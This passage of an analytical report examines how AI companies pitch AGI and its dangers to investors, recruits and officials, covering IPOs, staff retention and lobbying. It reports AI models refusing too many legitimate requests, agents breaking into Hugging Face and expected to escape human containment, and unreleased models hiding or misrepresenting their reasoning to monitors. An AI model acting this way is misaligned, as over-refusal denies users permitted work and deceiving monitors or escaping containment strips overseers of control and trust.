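Trading began the next day at $111.50. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the price fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17. That was still a good result on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) adds that American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

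The 94 pages of risks didn't prevent a record sale, but they may have lowered the price a little. Nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic had never warned about anything. It is just as hard to show that the warnings attracted buyers, since a twelvefold increase in revenue could also have done so. Most professional investors probably learned little about extinction from the prospectus. Axios had remarked in June that Wall Street already knew the stories of Anthropic and OpenAI very well.

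### How the tone changed before the offerings

OpenAI and Anthropic both sounded alarmed in June, when Anthropic called for an option to pause development, but by late summer their tones had diverged. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes announcements the two companies made shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, when Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus and OpenAI was at an earlier stage.

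OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking capabilities at first. It warned that its safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published an essay about a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He expected more agents to escape human containment, and future agents to pay for their own computing.

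Meanwhile, Anthropic was trying to make its models less cautious, because customers had complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. It released new versions that it said would intervene 85% less often over medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often over cybersecurity.

Anthropic's behavior is weak evidence against the idea that AI companies frighten the public to help sell shares. Its offering was closer than OpenAI's, so it should have had more reason to do this, but it did the opposite. The evidence is weak because both companies had other reasons for their tone. Anthropic was responding to dissatisfied customers, and OpenAI had to reassure governments after the break-in.

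Axios expected both companies to keep alternating between optimism and caution. OpenAI tried to satisfy both investors and regulators in one announcement by promising a broad release while restricting the most dangerous capabilities.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax went public ten months before Anthropic did, when both Chinese companies were much smaller and making heavy losses. In 2024 Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million. Robyn Mak, a Reuters columnist, writes that investors would once have considered such companies too young for a stock exchange. But private money had become scarce, and officials were directing government funds towards hardware.

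Hong Kong has special listing rules for technology companies that can't meet its usual financial tests, and both developers used them. Applicants must show that their products belong to an approved sector. Artificial intelligence is one, with subcategories for AI-powered algorithms and for AI solutions that particular industries can use. Zhipu's draft prospectus therefore includes a table that fits its models into those subcategories. One example is software that monitors city buses and estimates when they will arrive. Companies that emphasise applications in listing documents may be doing so only to meet the exchange's requirements.

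Zhipu was open about its larger ambition. The summary of its prospectus runs to more than 20 pages and mentions AGI in two places. Near the beginning, the company says it was founded on the "bold idea" of pursuing AGI in China. Later, it lists AGI third among twelve major risks, warning that its development is at an early stage and that nobody can be sure of achieving it. The summary spells out the abbreviation but doesn't define the term. It mostly refers to "general-purpose large models", and Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the money it raised on research into them.

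Those twelve major risks do not include a catastrophe caused by AI. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI might arrive and go badly wrong, whereas Zhipu warned that it might not arrive. Tang has discussed the dangers of superintelligence elsewhere, so Zhipu's leaders were aware of them.

MiniMax avoids the term AGI in the first lines of its prospectus summary. It says it is working towards AI capable of "the full range of human intellectual tasks", including learning, reasoning and planning, which is a reasonable definition of AGI. It uses this definition again in the financial section. Yet a company profile that Caproasia reproduces calls MiniMax an "Artificial General Intelligence technology company" and says it is advancing "towards AGI".

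MiniMax seems to have preferred the term "AGI" in its publicity and a description of it in its prospectus. Hong Kong law, like American law, can make directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, which gives their lawyers a reason to avoid a term with several meanings. MiniMax was probably not trying to conceal its goal, since any informed reader would recognise it from the description.

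More surprisingly, MiniMax, a Chinese company, includes the basic argument about misaligned AI in its risk factors for investors. It warns that AI models may pursue goals that conflict with the interests of users or society, that advanced systems could develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning or deception, and that competition could make these problems worse. The consequences it describes are damage to its reputation, attention from regulators and a loss of trust, which are far milder than those Anthropic describes.

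The legal incentives are similar in both places, so they don't explain why Anthropic mentioned extinction and MiniMax didn't. The companies' histories may explain the difference. Anthropic had been warning about extinction for years and would have looked inconsistent if it had stopped, but MiniMax had no comparable record.

Both listings succeeded. The South China Morning Post reports that Zhipu raised a net HK$4.17 billion (about $535 million) by selling more than 37 million shares at HK$116.20 each, a price that valued the company at HK$51.16 billion. Its shares opened 3.3% higher on January 8 and closed up about 13%. MiniMax sought a similar sum at HK$151 to HK$165 a share, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its shares roughly doubled on January 9, their first day of trading.

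The company that avoided the word AGI had the better debut, but its consumer products, which have more than 200 million users, are a more likely reason than its wording. Wang Lixing, who runs the investment bank China Renaissance, said that investors had stopped valuing AI companies on a broad story and were examining their applications and the quality of their models (Caixin Global, 2025).

Zhipu became more outspoken about AGI after it listed. Its first annual results as a public company appear under its registered name, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. They include this formula:

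AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for using a model. Nobody can calculate the formula's result, because the "upper bound of intelligence" has no unit. But Zhipu used the formula to tell shareholders that building more intelligent models and selling more of their output are parts of the same plan. It supported this claim with business results, including a 30% price rise for its coding service and more than 242,000 paying developers. It also called itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI".

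A few months earlier, Zhipu had listed the uncertainty of AGI among the major risks in its prospectus. The two statements are compatible, since people can have faith in something uncertain. But the prospectus carried the liability that comes with offering shares. Management had more room to promote its vision in the annual results, which came out when investors could already trade the shares.

Listing on a stock exchange didn't make Zhipu quieter about AGI, and its talk of AGI didn't deter investors. In July 2026, according to The Standard (2026), Zhipu set out to raise about $4 billion more by selling shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698, roughly 14 times the original price. Rising demand for its models could explain much of that increase.

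### What Shanghai asks for

Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that Zhipu also intends to apply to list in mainland China, on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Sci-Tech Innovation Board. This market for technology companies opened in 2019. DeepSeek may list in Shanghai too. In 2025, Chinese regulators let AI companies use the board's existing listing route for businesses that aren't yet profitable.

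On June 17, 2026, the exchange issued a guideline for companies that develop AI models. It requires core technology or work on national tasks, large-scale use of the models, and places in benchmark rankings, which compare models on standard tests. A founder's prediction of when AGI will arrive does not meet any of these requirements.

The requirements favour claims that the exchange can check, such as a company's usage or ranking, over claims that it can't, such as being two years from AGI. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it would fail the test of use at scale whatever its researchers had achieved, while DeepSeek would find that test much easier.

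These requirements don't penalise an interest in AGI either. Benchmark rankings reward general ability, which a laboratory pursuing AGI is trying to improve, though companies can also raise their scores by training for the tests. A company could pursue AGI in its research and still follow the guideline closely by describing the results in terms of technology, users and test scores. Its prospectus might then look restrained to a foreign reader, even if its plans hadn't changed.

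### Alibaba's superintelligence speech

Alibaba has been listed in New York since 2014 and in Hong Kong since 2019, so its chief executive, Eddie Wu, isn't subject to the special limits on a first offering, and he has used that freedom to talk about AGI. At the company's annual cloud conference in September 2024, he said that AI had advanced faster in the previous 22 months than in any earlier period, but that the change AGI would bring had only begun (TMTPost, *We Remain in Early Stage of AGI Transformation*, 2024).

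Wu was much bolder at the same conference on September 24, 2025, where he said that AGI was now certain to arrive and would be only a beginning, because the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. He described three stages: AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally surpasses them. He also predicted that only five or six giant cloud computing platforms would survive worldwide. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, so his predictions also gave customers a reason to buy its services and investors a reason to buy its shares.

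Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose about 9% that day, to their highest price in almost four years. Investors may have been rewarding the talk of superintelligence, but Alibaba had also given them several other reasons to buy. Wu said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Alibaba also announced a partnership with Nvidia, new data centres abroad and Qwen3-Max, its largest model so far.

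One day's share price doesn't show which of these announcements moved it. The extra spending and the Nvidia partnership were more concrete than the prediction, and either could have raised the price without it. The episode is better evidence against the idea that investors punish Chinese executives for talking about superintelligence, because the shares rose even though Wu made it the theme of his most important speech of the year.

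## Researchers as an audience

Researchers who join a company because of what its chief executive says about AGI have more at stake than shareholders, who can sell their shares the same day they doubt the executive's forecasts. These researchers turn down other offers and may spend years on the work. Once hired, they can compare the executive's statements with unreleased models that almost no investor or official has seen.

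### Mission as part of the pay

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares the market for leading AI researchers to a professional sports draft. There are only a few hundred of these researchers, so an employer that can offer them something besides money has a large advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could earn $3 million a year doing work they find dull, but would accept $2 million to work on something they consider important. The employer with the important work saves $1 million a year, or $300 million if 300 researchers feel the same way. The cost of raising pay grows with each researcher who gets a raise, but the same mission can attract all of them.

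The lower salary also screens out applicants who care only about money, since they will take the $3 million instead. But if the researchers who accept it decide that the company has abandoned its mission, they will ask for the full $3 million or leave. A leader who recruits this way therefore has a financial reason to stick to the mission, or at least appear to.

Postdoctoral biologists often receive several job offers at once, so economists could compare what different employers would pay the same person. They found that jobs offering more science paid less, including jobs outside universities. The pattern appears only when comparing offers to the same person, probably because the best scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom.

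The discount varies widely among scientists. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would want from an employer that restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay. Those who published to advance knowledge wanted more than those who published mainly for their careers, and more able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. An employer that restricts publishing may therefore have to offer the largest premiums to keep the scientists it most needs.

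AI researchers may not behave like biologists. A biologist will also find out fairly soon whether a new employer keeps a promise to allow publishing, while a promise to build AGI safely could take many years to test.

### OpenAI's founding emails

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made many of its early emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk already feared AI and could pay for a laboratory, so even this private message was partly a pitch.

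OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it should later become less open. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He thought the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. But he considered sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

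Sutskever's email is unusually clear evidence of strategy. While OpenAI was presenting openness to the public as a principle, he was telling his fellow founders that it was useful for hiring and that they should eventually give it up. But his reason for giving it up was the danger of unsafe AI. He was writing to three colleagues when OpenAI had no product to advertise and no regulator to influence, so the email is also good evidence that his fear was genuine.

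Altman didn't expect the mission alone to keep researchers at OpenAI. Around the launch, he feared DeepMind would try to outbid OpenAI for its new staff, and asked Musk to approve raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. "I think they’re all motivated by the mission here," he wrote, but he thought a rise would show OpenAI would look after them. By February 2016, OpenAI was offering the founding team $275,000 a year plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Later recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, which they could take as shares. Sutskever reportedly earned more than $1.9 million in 2016.

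OpenAI could not have outbid Google for many researchers. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although it had announced a $1 billion commitment at Musk's urging.

### Who stays at Anthropic

Anthropic has attracted researchers who share its founders' concern about safety. Figures from two firms suggest it is also good at keeping staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees remained after two years. Zeki, whose data Nolan reports, counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

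| Company | Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure in 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Its retention figures are fairly old, though. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was new and small. The figures draw on LinkedIn profiles, which people update themselves, sometimes inaccurately, and the comparison with Meta includes staff who don't work on AI. The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is only two percentage points.

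Zeki's measure favours companies that are growing quickly, because they hire many people regardless of how many leave. Zeki puts the average annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. These rough estimates suggest that growth isn't the only reason Anthropic does better on this measure.

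The figures don't show that people stay because of safety. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to its culture, researchers' autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers. Employees also had shares that were rising very quickly in value. By June 2026, SignalFire (2026) thought leading AI laboratories were becoming more like large technology companies, with sales and legal departments.

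DeepMind's staff losses are better evidence that the nature of the work matters. In 2025, it began holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months and made it harder to publish others. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which puts much less emphasis on safety. Current and former staff also blamed the departures on low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

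Anthropic's success has made it harder to tell who cares about its mission. Joining in 2021 meant betting on a company with no product, so taking a job there was some evidence of commitment. By August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers and preparing a share listing that could make its staff rich. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) says that Amodei had reportedly become worried about keeping employees who were genuinely committed to the mission.

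Anthropic's interviewers reportedly began asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they would not be happy. Candidates give up nothing by saying they would accept the loss, and some applicants spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching, so a committed candidate and a well-prepared one may sound alike. Paying new staff less in shares would test their commitment better, but Anthropic would probably lose some to competitors.

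### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta used an ambitious goal and very high pay to recruit researchers. It created a unit called Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Pay in the field was already high, but far lower than that. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts DeepMind's staffing costs in 2014 at about $345,000 per employee, and pay for top software engineers around 2023 at more than $700,000.

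Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Matching them would also have been expensive, since a $10 million raise for one researcher becomes $1 billion in raises if 99 equally good colleagues ask for and get the same.

Researchers who turned Meta down gave up a lot of money, which would normally be a costly signal that they believed in their employer's mission. But they could expect their existing shares to gain value. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing in November 2026, so staying might have been the better choice even for an employee who cared only about money.

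Zuckerberg's campaign also shows that an American company can recruit for superintelligence without saying much about its dangers.

### What staff can check

If a company's leaders didn't believe their own warnings, they would have to hide their disbelief from the people building the technology. Suppose 1,000 employees knew the warnings were insincere, and each had a 0.2% chance of saying so publicly each year. The chance that all of them would keep quiet for three years is about 0.25%. If just seven founders knew, the chance would be about 96%. The lack of a public confession is therefore strong evidence against a pretence known to most of the staff, but very weak evidence against one known only to a few leaders.

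Employees who have spoken publicly have mostly accused their leaders of taking the danger too lightly. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to build superintelligence because they trusted no competitor to do it as responsibly.

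Coxon told readers that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had given up Anthropic equity to say so. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could have gained from publicity that made AI look powerful. But he was also giving politicians a reason to restrict OpenAI, which seems unlikely to raise its value.

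He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would force it to later. He also thought that Anthropic's staff were sometimes too suspicious of OpenAI and China, and that this made it easier to justify carrying on.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly while still working there. He confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. In a fuller version of the reply, quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. An executive who only wanted to advertise Anthropic's technology might have welcomed the 10%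 estimate, but would have had little reason to want customers to read that the company lacked such a plan.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, senior staff aren't scaring junior colleagues with claims they don't believe themselves. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

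All three work on safety at a company that attracts people who worry about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but better evidence that they mean what they say. The size of Coxon's audience does not make him more likely to be right either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because public hostility to data centres had grown between the two posts.

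People outside Anthropic's safety teams are also concerned. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable,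 while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes critics who see such warnings as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing, but notes that the companies are often warning about models that outsiders haven't seen. Mills's sources were describing such models. Investors could be attracted by news that Anthropic has much more powerful systems in reserve, but learning that it may never be able to sell them should deter them.

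Mills's sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That doesn't contradict Marks, because a senior researcher isn't necessarily an executive. It also differs from accusing executives of insincerity, since an executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still release a model because a competitor is about to release one.

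Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Staff are well placed to see whether the companies keep these promises. They can also tell the public, as somebody did after Amodei explained to employees why Anthropic would take Gulf money.

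The staff's statements, like the 2024 survey of AI researchers, are evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger. They are little help in explaining when executives choose to stress it, because ordinary researchers don't usually see how executives plan a speech or a prospectus.

### How Chinese companies recruit

Liang Wenfeng made the difficulty of AGI part of DeepSeek's appeal to researchers. In interviews with the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves) in 2023 and 2024, he said he cared more about ability and curiosity than experience, and that the world's hardest problems attracted the best people most. He thought China undervalued such people because it attempted little fundamental innovation, which gave them few chances to prove themselves. DeepSeek let researchers use its computing cluster without asking for approval. Liang also saw publishing and open models as a way to attract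 staff, because engineers take pride in having others build on their work.

Liang's reasoning is close to Sutskever's in 2016, except that Liang gave it openly and without planning to stop. In 2026 he told potential investors that DeepSeek would put AGI ahead of revenue, which matched what he had been telling recruits.

Larger companies compete for the same people. In early 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a group called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research and promised its members more freedom and less frequent performance reviews. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, and he now argues that a large company can offer researchers data from its own businesses, while start-ups have to buy such data.

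When Zhipu listed its shares in January 2026, Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company's lasting goal was to let "machines think like humans", according to the newsletter article *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax’s IPOs*. He promised a full return to research on the underlying models and a new department, X-Lab, where younger researchers could try unproven ideas. Zhipu let the business publication LatePost print the letter, so investors were also part of its audience.

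When Tang was writing, Zhipu had to worry about losing people to richer companies. It had given some employees shares after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and staff thought this had steadied morale. One investor said the listing would turn such incentives from "drawing pies", a Chinese expression for empty promises, into real benefits. Like Altman in 2015, Tang could offer researchers a mission but also needed to pay them.

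### Two meanings of risk

At the AGI-Next summit, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, the speakers talked a good deal about risk, usually the risk that a research project would fail. Yao said that Chinese researchers preferred "safer problems", meaning ones that someone had already shown how to solve. If somebody proved that a method worked, a Chinese team could reproduce it within months, but few people wanted to explore something like continual learning without knowing whether it was possible.

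Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, agreed. He said wealthy Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, while wealthy Chinese would have preferred something safe. Delivering products to customers also took most of his team's computing power, leaving little for long-term research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years at 20%, which he considered very optimistic. But he thought younger researchers were becoming bolder. Tang named Lin and Yao among those willing to take big risks.

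The speakers also had a sense of mission. Lin said that anyone who didn't aim to help all of humanity might do better not to work on AI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot mentioned fear only to argue against giving in to it. He quoted a reply from his company's model, Kimi, that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

Danger came up mainly in the closing remarks by Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor. He said that many people feared AI would become a conscious being, and that company leaders might not need to think that far ahead but did need to consider alignment and governance. He questioned whether machines should align with humans, since people can be greedy and deceptive, and thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines. ChinaTalk's translation covers only about half of the original discussion, so the speakers may have said more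 about danger than it records.

### Why danger attracts recruits mainly in America

Companies in both countries talk about AGI to recruit researchers. Whether they also talk about its dangers may depend partly on how many of the people they want to hire are worried about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is recruiting from a pool of 1,000 researchers and that an ordinary pitch persuades 10% of them. A pitch about preventing catastrophe persuades 30% of the worried researchers but only 8% of the others. If 200 are worried, switching to the second pitch gains the company 40 worried recruits and loses it 16 others. If only 20 are worried, it gains 4 and loses about 20.

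American companies had a larger pool of worried researchers to recruit from than Chinese companies did. Philanthropists and researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, had spent years building a movement around AI safety, and many of its members wanted jobs in the field. China has safety researchers at universities and state-backed laboratories, but had no movement of similar size. The difference may reinforce itself, because students have less reason to specialise in safety if few employers ask for it.

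Speakers at AGI-Next also thought China was behind and lacked people willing to try unproven ideas, so it made sense for them to appeal to courage. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already work with some of the most capable models in the world, so what could go wrong is a more pressing question for them. If this explanation is right, Chinese companies should say more about danger as their models improve, even if the number of safety specialists stays the same.

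It is much harder to know what Chinese staff think than what American staff do. No Chinese researcher has had a public exchange with colleagues like the one between Coxon and Hubinger, but criticising an employer's or the government's plans for AI can carry greater risks in China. Researchers there may not be worried, or they may be worried and prefer not to say so publicly.

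## What Washington rewards

Researchers can quit if they stop believing an executive, while officials can change the rules that the executive's company has to follow. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, what American officials want to hear about AI has changed, and so has much of what the companies tell them.

### What officials can give or withhold

The federal government buys AI, and its contracts also reassure other customers. It also decides which countries may buy advanced American chips. Nvidia wants to sell more of them abroad, while Amodei wants strict controls to hold back Chinese developers. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and a friendly administration can help companies get all three faster. Legislators decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Congress can also override state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption.

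Some of these decisions matter far more to a company than others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model earns its developer $500 million a month more than the one it replaces. A law requiring the company to publish its safety plans might cost it $5 million a year in staff time, while a law requiring a three-month wait for a licence would cost it $1.5 billion per model. Asking for licences therefore looks like a costly signal, but only if Congress might agree. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost is $15 million per model, which a company may consider a fair price for the goodwill of senators who could otherwise write a worse law.

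### From licences to a light touch

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups or open-source developers. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them before.

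Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and lighter treatment of much weaker ones. In July Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. No licensing bill was close to passing, so neither Altman nor Amodei risked much revenue. But both had talked about the danger years before they needed anything from the Senate.

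By early 2025 AI executives were addressing a new administration. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The next day Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. In February, soon after DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

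In March OpenAI sent the White House its advice for a national AI plan. The company argued that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It counted 781 AI bills in the states and proposed relief from them for companies that cooperated voluntarily with a federal office. In May Altman returned to the Senate to address the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation. Altman had asked for licences two years earlier, but now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

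| | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Altman, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that does serious harm or escapes control | Losing the lead to an authoritarian China | Losing the lead through heavy rules and slow building |
| Approval before release | A federal licence for the most capable models | Voluntary cooperation with a federal office | "Disastrous" |
| China | A reason not to regulate clumsily | The central argument | Not far behind |
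| State law | Not among his main requests | Federal relief from state bills | One light federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules |

OpenAI's models became much more capable between the two hearings, and the company hadn't announced that it could control a superintelligence, so Altman's argument from 2023 should have become stronger. Politics explains the change in his position more easily than technical progress does. DeepSeek did give OpenAI a sincere reason for part of the change, since a delay does more harm when a rival is close. But in its Charter OpenAI had treated a close race as a danger in itself, and in March 2025 it cited one as a reason for fewer rules.

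Anthropic also wrote to the White House that March. It asked the government to build up its ability to test models for threats to national security, and to tighten chip controls. It also predicted that AI matching Nobel prizewinners in most fields would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic still warned of dangers, but it chose the ones that a government worried about security and China would take most seriously. Amodei discussed American AI leadership with a foreign-policy audience the same month, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

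Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) why Anthropic had asked for so little. Most policymakers had wanted to leave AI alone, he wrote, so Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data about jobs. He called these measures "not enough" but said they had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic had therefore adapted its requests to what policymakers might accept, while OpenAI had also changed how it described the risks.

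In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI went back to describing the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, although it still opposed a patchwork of state rules for ordinary AI. The White House had not become more favorable to regulation by then, so the reversal is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI only says what the administration wants to hear.

### State bills and campaign money

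A bill tests a company's stated position better than a hearing does, because it might become law. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue those that failed to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, which fit Altman's 2023 testimony, but in 2025 he argued against federal approval too.

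Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and got many of them. It then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain of this. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Its successor, SB 53, asks for much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it and had urged him to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed it.

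New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised an early version as too broad, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

Support grew as the laws became less burdensome. Anthropic's lukewarm letter about SB 1047 is probably the most informative of these positions, because the bill was about to pass the legislature and would have exposed Anthropic itself to lawsuits.

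Trump sided with the opponents of state rules in December 2025, when he signed an executive order against those he considered "burdensome" (Fortune, 2026). An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so companies that wanted pre-emption still needed Congress to act. The 2026 elections gave them a chance to influence who sat in it.

Leading the Future, a political spending group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others. It supports a single, light national framework for regulating AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman has been its biggest donor, and people consider Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public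 First Action, an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

This spending makes OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 harder to take at face value. The paper suggested ways to share the gains from AI, such as a public wealth fund and a four-day working week, and made proposals on auditing and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI told Fortune that it was "a real improvement" on earlier documents, but he also pointed to Leading the Future's lobbying. Brockman's donations are personal, so OpenAI was not strictly contradicting itself. Still, between the paper and the donations, officials could find something they liked whether or not they wanted rules.

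### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost government business over a position it had stated in public. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, on terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

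Amodei refused in February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth carried out his threat. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Altman said the agreement included the same two limits, and later admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

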